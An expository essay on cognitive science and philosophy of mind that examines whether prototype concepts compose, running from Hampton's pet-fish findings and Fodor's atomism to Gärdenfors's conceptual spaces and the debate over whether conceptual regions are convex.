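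The person then looks for conflicting properties. A necessary property always overrides a typical one, so a pet fish has gills because fish must have them, even though pets typically have lungs. If neither property is necessary, the choice depends on their importance, the context, and how well each fits with everything else. If both are necessary, the combination fails. For example, someone may say that a fish cannot also be a bird, because fish must have gills and birds must have lungs.

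Hampton shows how this could produce the guppy effect with four attributes:

| Attribute | Pet | Fish | Pet fish | Guppy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | home | sea, lake or river | home | home |
| Do people eat it? | no | often | no | no |
| Breathes with | lungs | gills | gills | gills |
| Limbs | four legs | fins | fins | fins |

The guppy matches pets on two attributes, fish on two, and pet fish on all four.

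To test the model, Hampton asked some people to list the properties of sports, of games, and of sports that are also games, and did the same for other pairs of concepts. Other people rated how important each property was for each concept. Hampton (2017) reports in *Compositionality and Concepts* that a property's importance for the two concepts predicted its importance for their combination with a correlation of about 0.8. This is close to the highest value one could expect, because the ratings had a reliability of only 0.85.

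Some of the exceptions were properties that people attributed to one part but not to the combination. Pets are cuddly and birds fly south in winter, but people did not think either was true of pet birds. Others were emergent properties, which people consider typical of the combination but of neither part. Pet birds live in cages and talk, although neither pets nor birds usually do. Hampton and Jönsson note that people judged talking impossible for birds but possible for pet birds.

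People may know that pet birds live in cages from visits to pet shops, or they may reason that a bird without a cage would not remain a pet for long. When nobody has seen an example, people have to reason. Hampton asked people to imagine a fruit that is also a kind of furniture. Because fruit rots, some proposed replacing the furniture every week, some imagined a fruit that ripens extremely slowly, and others left it attached to the vine. None of these solutions is part of the prototype of a fruit or of furniture, and this reliance on outside knowledge is central to the dispute over whether models that compute a phrase's prototype from its words are compositional.

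### Sports which are games

If people decide what belongs to a combined concept by how similar things are to a composite prototype, their decisions may break the rules of logic. Hampton tested this with 36 people, who first said which of 43 recreational activities were sports and which were games. Four weeks later, they said which were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". They accepted 25% of the activities they had called games but not sports, and 54% of those they had called sports but not games.

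Overextension means accepting an item as a member of a combined concept while denying that it belongs to one of the parts. If people had changed their minds at random, they would often have made the opposite error too, rejecting an activity from the combined concept after accepting it as both a sport and a game. They did so in only 11% of cases. Results were similar for six other pairs of concepts, including pets which are birds and dwellings which are buildings.

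Being a sport also counted for more than being a game. Hampton attributes this to the number of important properties in each concept. Suppose a composite prototype has seven properties, five from one concept and three from the other, with one shared. An item's typicality in the first concept will then predict its typicality in the combination better than its typicality in the second will. The concepts that had more influence on membership did have a larger number of important properties.

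Overextension also occurs without the awkward "which are" phrasing. People deny that a blackboard is furniture but accept that it is school furniture. They also agree both that school furniture is a type of furniture and that some school furniture is not furniture. Martin Jönsson showed people a video of a man who was clearly smoking but was not a typical example of someone walking. According to Hampton, everyone agreed that the man was smoking and 39% agreed that he was walking, but 70%, almost exactly the average of those two figures, agreed that he was "smoking and walking".

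Phrases with "or" raise a similar problem. In one of Hampton's studies, nobody called a mushroom a fruit and half called it a vegetable, but 90% said it was a fruit or a vegetable.

### Two features out of three

An example from Hampton shows why similarity to a composite prototype leads to overextension. Suppose that concept A has three features and concept B has three different features, and that an item belongs to either concept if it has at least two of that concept's three features. The composite prototype has all six features, so a natural threshold for the combination is four, the same proportion as two out of three.

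| Features of A | Features of B | Is it an A? | Is it a B? | Total | Is it in the combination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | yes | yes | 4 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | yes | no | 4 | yes |

The item with three features of A and one of B is not a B, but it belongs to the combination because its extra A feature makes up for the missing B feature. Requiring five features would exclude it, but would also exclude the item with two of each, which is both an A and a B. No threshold classifies both items correctly. The problem does not arise for concepts with strict definitions. If A and B each require all three of their features, the combination requires all six, and anything with all six is both an A and a B.

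In this example, the composite model also makes a prediction that logic does not. An item with two features of A and one of B is already an A, so by the rules of logic a third A feature should not affect whether it is both an A and a B. But in the composite model the third A feature raises the item's total from three to four, which is enough to include it in the combination. Hampton tested this in 1996 with cartoon faces that were clearly adult but only borderline happy. People were more likely to call such a face a "happy adult" if it was a more typical adult, although nobody doubted that the less typical faces were adults too.

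Hampton considers the conjunction fallacy a related case. In 1983 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most people judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is a mistake, because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. But Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than she resembles a typical bank teller, so people who judge probability by resemblance will make it.

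People are less clearly mistaken about chess. Someone who denies that chess is a sport but calls it "a sport which is a game" may be using "sport" more loosely in the phrase. Hampton thinks that a concept can lose some of its usual properties when people combine it with another. If so, people are not contradicting themselves, but "sport" does not make the same contribution to every expression that contains it, which violates Fodor and Pylyshyn's principle of compositionality.

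## Fodor's argument that prototypes do not compose, and the replies

If the word "sport" contributes different things to different phrases, then either concepts are less compositional than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed, or the prototype of a sport is not the concept of a sport. Fodor concluded that the prototype is not the concept. He argued for this with Ernest Lepore in *The red Herring and the pet fish* and again in *Prototypes and Compositionality*, and the argument runs as follows:

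1. Concepts compose: the contents of a complex concept's parts, and the way they combine, fix its content.
2. Prototypes do not compose: the prototypes of the parts do not fix the prototype of the whole.
3. Therefore concepts are not prototypes.

Fodor thought the failure of prototypes to compose was "as certain as anything ever gets in cognitive science". He was less sure of the familiar argument that concepts must compose because people can think an unlimited number of thoughts. A computer with a separate memory stays the same machine when its memory is expanded, so it makes sense to ask what it could do with unlimited memory. But adding units to a neural network arguably produces a different network. Fodor therefore conceded that a sane person could doubt the argument from unlimited thought.

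He preferred to use ordinary descriptions as examples. A farmhand who hears "fetch the brown cow" can find the right animal without knowing its name or having seen it before, because "brown" and "cow" mean in this phrase what they mean everywhere else. By contrast, a name like "the Iron Duke" picks out a man whether or not he has anything to do with iron, but only for people who already know whom it names.

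### Goldfish and purple apples

A goldfish is a poor example of a pet and a poor example of a fish, but an excellent example of a pet fish. Fuzzy logic had trouble accounting for these typicality scores, but one can avoid that problem by building a prototype for the phrase. Fodor's objection concerns where the properties in that prototype come from. Pet fish typically live in tanks, but neither pets nor fish typically do. If meanings were prototypes, Fodor argues, someone could know what "pet" and "fish" mean and still not know what "pet fish" means.

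Fodor thinks "pet fish" is not an idiom like "kick the bucket", because anything that is a pet fish is a pet and a fish, and anything that is both is a pet fish. Idioms don't allow such inferences.

Fodor also objects to the selective modification model, which makes a prototype for "purple apple" by moving the apple's colour votes to purple and giving colour more weight. An apple need not be red, but a purple apple has to be purple, and no finite weight captures that necessity. Fodor concludes that the logical form of the phrase, not the apple's prototype, determines the weight. Hampton's composite model can account for this case because it keeps any property that is necessary for one of the parts, and being purple is necessary for purple things. But the classical theory called a list of necessary properties a definition, so the model relies here on an idea from the theory that prototypes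 replaced.

Fodor thinks such examples have a general cause. Suppose that brown cows are dangerous, although brown things and cows usually are not. The danger is a fact about brown cows, so it cannot be derived from the concept of brown or the concept of cow. Only what follows from the definitions of the parts is sure to carry over to the whole and to make up its entire meaning. Any theory that builds concepts out of what is usually true of things will therefore have the same problem, however it combines them.

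### Things that are not cats

Some complex concepts seem to have no prototype. If "cat" has a definite extension, so does "not a cat", which applies to everything that isn't a cat. But those things have nothing in common except that they are not cats. A bagel is a good example of something that is not a cat, but it can't be the prototype, because things don't become more like bagels as they become less like cats. Erasers and Tuesdays are not cats either, and they are nothing like bagels. Fodor and Lepore give another example, "pink if it's square", which is true of every pink square and of everything that isn't square.

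Hampton and Jönsson reply that no psychologist claimed that all concepts are prototypes. Nobody thinks people have a prototype of the imaginary number *i*, for example. They also suggest that people may count things as better examples of "not a cat" the less they resemble the prototype of a cat. A theorem would then be a better example than a dog, which seems right. Fodor accepts that a chair is a better example of a nonbird than a butterfly is, but he doubts that anything similar works for "chair or butterfly".

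The suggestion about reversing the cat prototype is good, and it is itself a case of composition, since the prototype of a cat and the word "not" are enough to produce the ranking. Hampton and Jönsson's remaining reply is weaker. They say that "not a cat" means little out of context and acquires typical properties in a context such as Christmas presents or road kill, and that "pink if it's square" lacks a prototype because nobody has a use for it. But people can work out what either phrase applies to without a context or a use. So people can have a complex concept without having a prototype for it, though this leaves open whether the concept of a cat is a prototype.

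### Concepts without structure

Fodor's alternative is conceptual atomism, the view that most concepts expressed by a single word have no internal structure. Laurence and Margolis call such concepts primitive. The concept "pet" contributes the property of being a pet to the content of "pet fish", "fish" contributes the property of being a fish, and nothing else goes into that content.

If "dog" has no parts, something outside it must make it a concept of dogs. For Fodor, this is a lawful connection between dogs and the symbol in a person's mind. Seeing a dog can sustain the connection, as can hearing the bell on its collar, trusting an expert, or finding tooth marks on bones from ancient Sumer, but no single route is essential. According to *The Proxytype Theory of Concepts* (2012), a person could in principle have the concept "dog" without the concept "animal", and two people with quite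 different beliefs about dogs can still share the concept. The prototype of a dog belongs with those beliefs. Fodor counts the discovery of typicality effects among the successes of cognitive science and thinks nearly everybody who has a concept also has its prototype, but he denies that the prototype is the concept.

Atomism makes it easy to explain how concepts combine, but its best-known problem is explaining how people learn them. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor had argued that nobody can learn a new basic concept, because learning one would mean testing a guess about what it applies to, and a person needs the concept to make the guess. In a workshop transcript from Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), he recalls that the usual response was "shock and outrage". In a 1996 passage reproduced by Lancaster University (2003), the philosopher Stephen Stich remarks that it is very hard to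 see how people could learn concepts without structure. He adds that this suited Fodor in 1981, who thought all such concepts were innate, which would mean that people are born with the concept of a truck.

Atomists also have to explain why "bachelors are unmarried" seems true by definition if "bachelor" has no parts. Fodor argues that people can tell whether a man is a bachelor only by finding out whether he is married. They have many ways of recognising a dog, most of which don't involve thinking about animals, so "dogs are animals" seems less like a definition. On this account, the impression of a definition comes from how people find things out. The account also correctly predicts that the impression comes in degrees.

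Molder (1999), in *Informational Atomism versus Inferential Role Semantics in Jerry Fodor's Concepts*, objects that Fodor's account leaves out the cognitive significance of concepts. Hampton and Jönsson object more specifically, noting that "Mary loves ice cream" is easier to understand than "Ice cream loves Mary", and "prime number" is easier than "prime cow". They argue that a rich concept of love, unlike an atomic one, can explain the difference because it includes what sorts of things can love. An atomist might answer that people find "Ice cream loves Mary" silly because they understand it and know something about ice cream. That answer seems adequate for this sentence, but it relies heavily on what people know, and atomism has no theory of that knowledge.

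### Letting in general knowledge

Hampton and Jönsson accept that prototypes do not compose in Fodor's sense, but they question whether concepts have to. In place of the strict principle, they propose that the parts of a complex concept and the way they combine fix its content "together with general knowledge". The prototype of a pet fish can then include knowledge of tanks, and the prototype of a pet bird can include the emergent properties that Hampton found.

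They argue that this weaker principle still explains what compositionality was supposed to explain. Rules for combining prototypes can draw on general knowledge and still apply to their own results, so "apartment dog" can be extended to "apartment dog coat" and then to "apartment dog coat cleaner". The rules can also account for systematicity, because anyone who can combine prototypes into "sports that are also games" can combine them into "games that are also sports".

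A principle that lets in all of a person's knowledge may be compatible with anything. Hampton and Jönsson acknowledge this risk but point out that their models still make predictions that experiments confirm. Fodor's brown cow example is harder for them to answer. Two strangers can use "the brown cow" successfully even if one believes that brown cows are dangerous and the other has no opinion, so the part of the content they rely on cannot include such beliefs.

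Hampton and Jönsson offer a second rule of combination. People can leave two prototypes unaltered and join them with a logical "and", so that something falls under the combination only if it falls under both. This would explain why people agree that "x is a flug which is also a loki" implies "x is a flug" without knowing what either word means. The rule conforms to logic, but it operates on what the prototypes apply to and doesn't produce typical properties for the phrase. Those still come from merging the prototypes with the help of general knowledge.

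*Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts* (Del Pinal, 2015) describes the view of the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who gives strict composition a smaller role. On Prinz's account, people interpret a phrase using whatever relevant beliefs they have, and combine the prototypes strictly only when they have none. For example, someone who has often seen pet fish knows that they live in tanks, while someone who has never seen or heard of one can still understand the phrase by combining the prototypes of "pet" and "fish", though the result is less accurate.

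This seems a better reply than abandoning composition, because understanding new phrases requires only that people can compose concepts, and they may understand familiar phrases in another way. This reply also implies that a person who learns about tanks now has a different concept of a pet fish, although "pet" and "fish" have not changed. Fodor would say that the person has the same concept and has learned a fact about pet fish. The goldfish example can't show which view is right, since the person knows the same things on both views.

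### A trout in the living room

Del Pinal wants to keep both prototypes and strict compositionality. He requires that every property in a phrase's prototype come from the prototypes of its words, and that the same operation apply to all phrases with the same grammatical form. For an adjective and a noun, the operation keeps the noun's properties except those the adjective replaces. When applied to fixed prototypes of pets and fish, the operation gives something like a trout that lives in the house and keeps its owner company.

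To improve on the trout, Del Pinal argues that people store much more information about a word than they use on any one occasion, and that context determines which information they use. In a 1983 experiment by Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben, people who read about Stacey milking "the animal" connected the word more easily with cows and goats than with horses and mules. When the sentence was about riding the animal, horses and mules were easier to connect with it. Similarly, "fish" may bring small ornamental fish to mind after "pet", and "pet" may suggest decoration more than companionship before "fish". Combining these selected prototypes gives a smallish ornamental fish.

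The prototype still does not include a tank. Del Pinal thinks that people's knowledge of language gives them a prototype without one, and that they add the tank afterwards from general knowledge. He sees no problem in this, because a prototype need not match the facts about a category. Most people would take a neon-green carrot to be inedible, and would keep that prototype even if someone grew neon-green carrots that turned out to be healthy.

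He limits the role of context to selecting stored information because a freer process would produce meanings that phrases do not have. For example, "Mary stopped the apple" cannot mean that she stopped eating it, even though this would be the most sensible thing for a speaker to mean.

Selection may presuppose more than Del Pinal suggests. For "pet" to call up ornamental fish and not trout, a person presumably has to associate pets with ornamental fish, and that association looks a lot like knowledge about pet fish. The theory may also be unfalsifiable if Del Pinal can assign every property that the words don't supply to later reasoning. He responds by proposing a test of whether people take much longer to reason out properties than to select them from memory, as his theory predicts.

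In 2000, the psychologists Johnson and Keil asked people to describe things such as an arctic bicycle, and most of the typical properties they listed were emergent. People said arctic bicycles had spiked tyres, for example, because the Arctic is icy and bicycles need traction. According to Del Pinal, most people took several minutes over such lists. But when Brian McElree and colleagues made people answer quickly in 2006, a property true only of a familiar phrase ("water pistols are harmless") became available just 84 milliseconds later than one also true of the noun ("water pistols have triggers"). Del Pinal infers from this short delay that people select the harmlessness of water pistols rather than reason it out. He found no experiment that had timed new phrases like "arctic bicycle" in the same way, so the comparison his theory needs was still missing.

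### Baby ducks and webbed feet

If people build the prototype of a phrase from the prototype of its noun, they should expect the noun's typical properties to carry over unless the adjective gives a reason to think otherwise. Connolly, Fodor and colleagues (2007), in *Why stereotypes don't even make good defaults*, tested this. They asked people to rate how likely sentences were to be true, on a scale from 1 to 10, with different groups judging the plain and modified versions of a sentence. The averages for each type of sentence, with an example, were:

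| What comes before the noun | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ducks have webbed feet | 8.3 |
| A typical modifier | Quacking ducks have webbed feet | 7.7 |
| An untypical modifier | Baby ducks have webbed feet | 7.0 |
| Two untypical modifiers | Peruvian baby ducks have webbed feet | 6.5 |

People were less sure what a duck's feet are like when the duck was described as Peruvian, although being Peruvian has no obvious bearing on feet. Connolly and colleagues concluded that people do not pass a noun's prototype on to a phrase containing it. They thought that people combine the bare concepts and then use their knowledge of the world to judge what the result is like.

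Jönsson and Hampton (2007), in *On prototypes as defaults*, reply that the criticised models never predicted constant ratings. In the selective modification model's apple example, shape has 29% of the total weight for "apple", but only 18% once "red" has doubled the weight of colour. In the composite model, a property that matters for only one of the two concepts keeps half its weight, unless it is necessary. Both models therefore allow a property to have less weight in a phrase, although inferring its likelihood from its weight requires a further assumption. Del Pinal adds that changes of weight cannot explain why "baby" lowers the ratings more than "quacking", since each is a single modifier.

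The pair also showed people the plain and modified sentences side by side and asked which was more likely to be true. People judged them equally likely in 69% of cases with a typical modifier, 61% with an untypical one and 60% with two untypical ones. When they preferred the plain sentence, they mostly explained that it was more sensible to say, or that they knew of a relevant difference, such as unripe peaches being less juicy. Jönsson and Hampton calculate that people lowered their rating without such a reason in fewer than one case in ten. Seeing both sentences may have encouraged people to treat them alike, so these figures probably reflect considered opinions better than first reactions. Even in the original study, the lowest average rating was well above the middle of the scale.

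Jönsson and Hampton go further and count the effect as support for prototypes. When people thought a property more likely for a noun, they also tended to think it more likely for the noun's modified forms, with correlations of .41 for one untypical modifier and .45 for two. This is weak support. An atomist who thinks people reason from their knowledge of ducks would expect the same correlation, because what is true of most ducks is usually true of most baby ducks.

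Their explanation of the falling ratings is more persuasive. If the modifier picks out an arbitrary subset of ducks, the best estimate for the subset is the figure for ducks in general, but that estimate is less reliable for smaller subsets. Untypical modifiers pick out smaller subsets, so they should lower confidence more. Jönsson and Hampton doubt that people reason this way, and offer the argument to show that carrying over the noun's properties is a sound strategy.

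Christina Gagné and Thomas Spalding proposed in 2014 that people hold a general belief that subcategories may lack some properties of the categories they belong to. Del Pinal reports that they used invented words, as in "blika ducks have webbed feet", and found a larger drop than for typical modifiers. Nobody knows anything about blika ducks, so the drop cannot come from facts about them. Del Pinal accepts the explanation and adds that people treat an unknown modifier as an untypical one.

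Such a belief is compatible with prototypes and with atoms. Atomists in particular have trouble explaining another finding, that people also judged "all strawberries have seeds" more likely than "all Lithuanian strawberries have seeds", although the second must be true if the first is. If people combined concepts by strict logic, they should notice that Lithuanian strawberries are strawberries. Atomists can attribute this to a mistake in later reasoning, but as Jönsson and Hampton point out, they have no account of that reasoning that would have predicted the mistake.

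### Prototypes as one part of a concept

Fodor's opponents concede much of his argument. Jönsson and Hampton "completely agree" that the prototypes of words do not fully determine the prototype of a phrase, and Del Pinal also needs general knowledge to explain why people think of pet fish as living in tanks. The claim that survives is therefore the weaker one, that the prototypes of "pet" and "fish" do not by themselves determine what people find typical of pet fish. If content must compose strictly, then a concept is not just a prototype.

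Even if prototypes do not compose, they could still be part of concepts. A concept might have both a prototype and a component that determines its extension, and only the latter might compose. To know what "brown cow" means, a person would then need to know only that it applies to things that are both brown and cows. "Cat" could have a prototype even if "not a cat" had none. Laurence and Margolis defended essentially this position. Paul Horwich and François Recanati rejected Fodor's assumption that whatever makes up the content of simple concepts must also make up the content of complex ones.

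Fodor can reply with his view that a complex concept's content includes only what it inherits from its parts. But this comes close to settling the matter by definition. If "concept" means everything a person regularly uses to classify dogs and think about them, then the concept of a dog includes the prototype, and no fact about pet fish shows that this use of the word is mistaken.

Del Pinal objects that the two-component view gives up too much by allowing complex concepts to lack prototypes, because words such as "real" and "perfect" seem to operate on prototypes. A real friend does not betray people, although some friends do, and a perfect gun shoots well, although some guns do not. Such words can also modify phrases, as "fake" does in "fake plastic gun". Someone who knew which things are plastic guns, but not what plastic guns are typically like, could not tell which features a fake one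 should copy.

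## Concepts as convex regions in a space of qualities

On the two-component view, one part of a concept determines what falls under it and another determines what is typical of it. A region in a geometric space could do both. Its boundary would determine which things belong to the concept, and their positions within the region would determine how typical they are. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors built a theory on this idea in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). A conceptual space is a geometric space whose dimensions are qualities, such as hue or size, and where distance represents dissimilarity.

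### Qualities, domains and distances

Each dimension is a way people can judge two things to be alike or different, such as temperature, weight or pitch. Psychologists call dimensions integral if a thing can't have a value on one without having a value on the others. Anything with a hue, for example, also has a saturation and a brightness. Dimensions are separable if people can judge one without the other. A domain is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all other dimensions. Colour, shape and taste are examples.

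Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, write out the distances that Gärdenfors proposed. Within a domain δ, distance is Euclidean, like distance measured with a ruler, except that each dimension d has a weight w_d:

d_δ(x, y) = √( Σ w_d · (x_d − y_d)² ), summed over the dimensions of the domain.

Between domains, distances simply add up, and each domain has a weight of its own:

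d(x, y) = Σ w_δ · d_δ(x, y), summed over the domains.

Adding distances in this way gives city-block or Manhattan distance, so called because someone walking through a grid of streets has to cover the distance east and the distance north separately. If all weights are 1, two things that differ by 3 on one dimension and by 4 on another are √(9 + 16) = 5 apart when the dimensions belong to the same domain, and 3 + 4 = 7 apart when they do not. The weights represent how much each quality matters, and they change with the context. Similarity falls with distance d as e^(−c·d), where the constant c determines how quickly it falls.

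Distance also defines betweenness. A point y lies between x and z if a detour through y adds nothing to the trip:

d(x, y) + d(y, z) = d(x, z).

Under Euclidean distance, the points between x and z form a straight line segment. Under city-block distance, they fill a box with x and z at opposite corners, because many routes through a grid are equally short. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points. In Euclidean space, a disc is convex and a crescent is not.

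Gärdenfors defines a natural property as a convex region of a single domain, and thinks most simple words for properties, such as "red" or "sweet", express natural properties. The definition excludes artificial properties like Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue after it. In a space of hue and time, grue covers two blocks that meet only at a corner or not at all, so some points between the blocks are not grue.

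A concept such as "apple" involves several domains. Gärdenfors represents it as a set of convex regions, one or more for each domain, together with a salience weight for each domain and the correlations between regions. A banana's colour, for instance, indicates how sweet it is.

Lieto and colleagues identify the prototype of a concept with the centre of its region, and measure an item's typicality by its closeness to that centre. A robin and a penguin can both lie inside the region for birds, with the robin near the centre and the penguin near the edge. The space can also represent exemplars, with each remembered bird as a point.

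### How prototypes divide a space

A person who has only a few prototypes can use them to divide up the whole space, by assigning each point to the nearest prototype. Mathematicians call the result a Voronoi tessellation, and the set of points assigned to one prototype is its cell. Under Euclidean distance every cell is convex, for the following reasons:

1. A point x is at least as close to the prototype p as to a rival q if |x − p|² ≤ |x − q|².
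2. When one multiplies out both sides, the term x·x cancels, which leaves 2x·(q − p) ≤ |q|² − |p|².
3. This inequality is linear in x, so the points that satisfy it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.
4. A half-space is convex. If x and z satisfy the inequality, then so does every point (1 − t)x + tz on the line between them, where t runs from 0 to 1.
5. The cell of p is the intersection of these half-spaces, one for each rival. A line between two points of the cell stays inside every half-space, so it stays inside the cell.

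The proof also works if the dimensions have different weights, as long as the weights are the same for every prototype, because weighting a dimension only stretches or shrinks its axis.

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone has prototypes for three kinds of container. The typical cup is 8 cm wide and 8 cm tall, the typical bowl is 16 by 8, and the typical vase is 8 by 24. Writing w for width and h for height, the inequality in step 2 gives three boundaries:

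- Cup and bowl: w = 12.
- Cup and vase: h = 16.
- Bowl and vase: h = 10 + w/2.

The boundaries meet at a container 12 cm wide and 16 cm tall, which is equally far from all three prototypes. Any container both narrower and shorter than this is a cup. A container 11 cm wide and 8 cm tall is 3 cm from the typical cup and 5 cm from the typical bowl, so it is a cup, but a less typical one than a container of the same height that is 9 cm wide. The three prototypes are therefore enough to classify every container and to rank the members of each kind by typicality.

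The prototype need not be at the centre of its cell. The cell for bowls has no limit on width, so it has no centre. Measuring typicality from the prototype and measuring it from the centre of the cell can therefore give different rankings, and a theory that uses both regions and prototypes must specify which measure it uses.

### Colour words in 110 languages

The proof shows that a certain way of classifying things would produce convex regions, but it doesn't show that people's concepts are convex. The best evidence that they are comes from colour, for which psychologists already have a suitable space. The axes of the L\*a\*b\* colour space run from black to white, red to green and blue to yellow, and the distance between two colours reflects how different they look.

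Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey* describes a survey that collected colour names from an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages. Each speaker named 330 coloured chips, shown one at a time. Jäger used these answers to test Gärdenfors's hypothesis in *Natural color categories are convex sets* (2009), and explained the method in a lecture, *The semantics of color terms* (2010).

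Individual speakers' answers are very noisy, so Jäger first smoothed them. He counted how many speakers used each term for each chip, then used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a dataset. Fifteen patterns explained 91.6% of the variation. He reconstructed the answers from these patterns alone and gave each chip the term that fitted it best.

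For every pair of terms, a program then looked for the flat boundary in colour space that best separated the chips of one term from those of the other. Each term's region was the intersection of the half-spaces on its side of these boundaries, so it had to be convex. On average, 93.7% of the chips lay in the convex region for their own term.

Smoothing may have removed some real exceptions along with the noise. But it used only the names people gave the chips, not the chips' positions in colour space, so it did not impose convex regions on the data. Jäger also found that the result depended little on how many patterns he kept.

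The criterion also has some support outside colour. According to *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026), Igor Douven found that the drawings of containers that people considered typical of a category formed mostly convex regions. There may also be a practical reason for convexity, since *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) reports that more convex colour systems are easier to learn.

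### Is convexity the right explanation?

Imel and Zaslavsky accept that the colour terms of real languages are highly convex, but doubt that convexity explains much about them. They measured a term's convexity by dividing the number of colour chips it covers by the number inside its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. A perfectly convex term scores 1. They then made 39 imaginary variants of each language by shifting all its terms around the colour chart by the same amount, so that the word for red, for example, might cover orange.

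The imaginary languages were also highly convex. Only 13% of the real languages were more convex than all of their variants, while 93% were more efficient than all of them. Imel and Zaslavsky call a language efficient if its words let a listener learn as much as possible about the colour for the amount of information they carry.

They also constructed 971,525 colour systems that were perfectly convex, many of them very inefficient. An efficient system also need not be convex. For example, someone giving directions may need only one word for going straight, whether forwards or backwards, and another for turning, whether left or right. On a circle of directions, each word covers two opposite parts, separated by the parts the other word covers.

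Skinner (2025), in *Convexity is a Fundamental Feature of Efficient Semantic Compression in Probability Spaces*, concluded the opposite, that convexity is essential to efficient colour naming. The disagreement probably comes from the inefficient systems used for comparison. Skinner produced them by randomly shuffling efficient systems and real languages, which scatters each term's colours and so makes the systems both less convex and less efficient. Imel and Zaslavsky looked specifically for systems that were convex but inefficient, and found many.

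Their results are compatible with Gärdenfors's claim that natural concepts must be convex, since he does not claim that every convex region is a natural concept. But if efficient colour systems are mostly convex anyway, the colour data give little reason to think that the mind prefers convex regions as such.

Imel and Zaslavsky also describe a possible counterexample. In Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, grandparents and grandchildren call each other by the same term. If one dimension of kinship is generation, the term covers people two generations above the speaker and two generations below, but not those in between. A defender of convexity could replace this dimension with the number of generations between two people regardless of direction, which is two in both cases. The term would then meet the convexity criterion, but this shows that the criterion can be tested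 only if researchers choose the dimensions before they look at the concepts.

### Hernández-Conde's case against convexity

In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, José Hernández-Conde argues that none of Gärdenfors's reasons for requiring convexity is compelling. One of those reasons was that convex regions fit well with prototypes. Hernández-Conde replies that prototypes only require regions to be star-shaped. A region is star-shaped if it has a central point such that everything between that point and any other point in the region is also in the region. A five-pointed star, for example, meets this condition but is not convex.

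To see why prototypes require no more than this, suppose that the item O is closer to the prototype P than to any rival Q, and that A lies between O and P. Then

d(A, Q) ≥ d(O, Q) − d(O, A) ≥ d(O, P) − d(O, A) = d(A, P),

so A is also closer to P than to Q. The argument needs only the triangle inequality, which says that a detour never makes a trip shorter. It therefore works for city-block distance, whereas the proof that cells are convex needs Euclidean distance.

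If the containers' width and height belonged to separate domains, the differences in width and height would be added to give the distance. A container 12 cm wide and 17 cm tall and one 20 cm wide and 21 cm tall would then both be nearest to the typical vase. But a container halfway between them, 16 cm wide and 19 cm tall, would count as a bowl, because it would be 11 from the typical bowl and 13 from the typical vase. Under Euclidean distance, all three are vases.

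Gärdenfors uses Euclidean distance within domains, but Hernández-Conde doubts that even this is accurate. Both kinds of distance belong to a family given by

d(x, y) = (Σ |x_i − y_i|^p)^(1/p),

where p is 1 for city-block distance and 2 for Euclidean distance. In experiments by Handel and Imai in 1972, the value that best fitted people's judgements about integral dimensions was 1.7. This is close to 2, but it can still produce cells that are not quite convex.

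Convexity can also fail under Euclidean distance if people trust some prototypes more than others. Hernández-Conde imagines someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but only a few foxes, and is therefore more reluctant to call an animal a fox. He suggests multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples the person has seen. With a single fox the factor is 2, and with hundreds of dogs it is almost 1. If the typical dog is at 0 on a line and the typical fox is at 3, an animal at x counts as a fox when 2|x − 3| < |x|, which holds between 2 and 6. The animals at 1 and 7 are then both dogs, although the one at 4, between them, is a fox.

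In *Convexity is an empirical law in the theory of conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors (2019) replies that Hernández-Conde misunderstood the criterion. He argues that convexity is a prediction about people's concepts, so it is a strength that it could turn out to be false. He agrees that prototypes alone require only star-shaped regions, and proposes the stronger condition of convexity as a hypothesis. He knows of no psychological data that support multiplying distances by a factor for the number of examples.

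Gärdenfors also denies that convex regions always come from prototypes. Words like "long" and "heavy" cover convex regions of their dimensions, but there is no prototype of length or weight. This answers the charge that he assumes a Voronoi tessellation everywhere, but it also weakens the case for convexity. Concepts like "apple" extend over several domains, and he adds distances between domains, so the tessellation cannot explain why the regions of such concepts should be convex.

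Hernández-Conde's examples of non-convex concepts are less successful. He points out that an apple has a dent at the top, so its shape is not convex. Gärdenfors answers that the criterion applies to the set of apple shapes rather than to each apple, so any shape between two apple shapes should also be a possible apple shape. He admits that nobody can test this directly until someone specifies the dimensions of shape.

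Another example is the swan, which is black or white but not grey. Gärdenfors replies that colour does not determine whether a bird is a swan, and that people would accept a yellow bird as a swan if it were like one in every other respect, just as European explorers accepted the black swans of Australia. The reply seems right for swans but would be harder to extend to apples, which can be red or green, because people use colour to recognise apples.

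### Children who are too tall

Bechberger and Kühnberger describe a different problem, which arises even if every region is convex. Children's heights depend strongly on their ages, so the region for "child" in a space of age and height should be a narrow diagonal band. But age and height belong to different domains, so the distance between two points is the sum of their distances in age and in height, known as city-block distance. Under this measure, a point lies between two others if it is anywhere in the box that has them at opposite corners, so the only convex regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. A box large enough to include babies and tall twelve-year-olds also includes a two-year-old who is 1.60 m tall.

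Gärdenfors's definition of a concept includes information about correlations, but Bechberger and Kühnberger note that he doesn't give a concrete way to represent it. Using Euclidean distance everywhere would allow a diagonal band. They reject this because domains would then no longer affect how distances combine, and because experiments suggest that people add differences when they compare things that vary in separable ways, such as size and brightness.

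Bechberger and Kühnberger propose star-shaped regions instead, built from several boxes that all overlap in a central area. For "child", one box might cover ages 0 to 8 and heights from 50 to 130 cm, and another ages 6 to 14 and heights from 110 to 165 cm. Together they exclude a two-year-old who is 160 cm tall. The overlap, from 6 to 8 years and 110 to 130 cm, serves as the prototype. To blur the edges, Bechberger and Kühnberger give a point outside the boxes a degree of membership equal to its similarity to the nearest point inside them.

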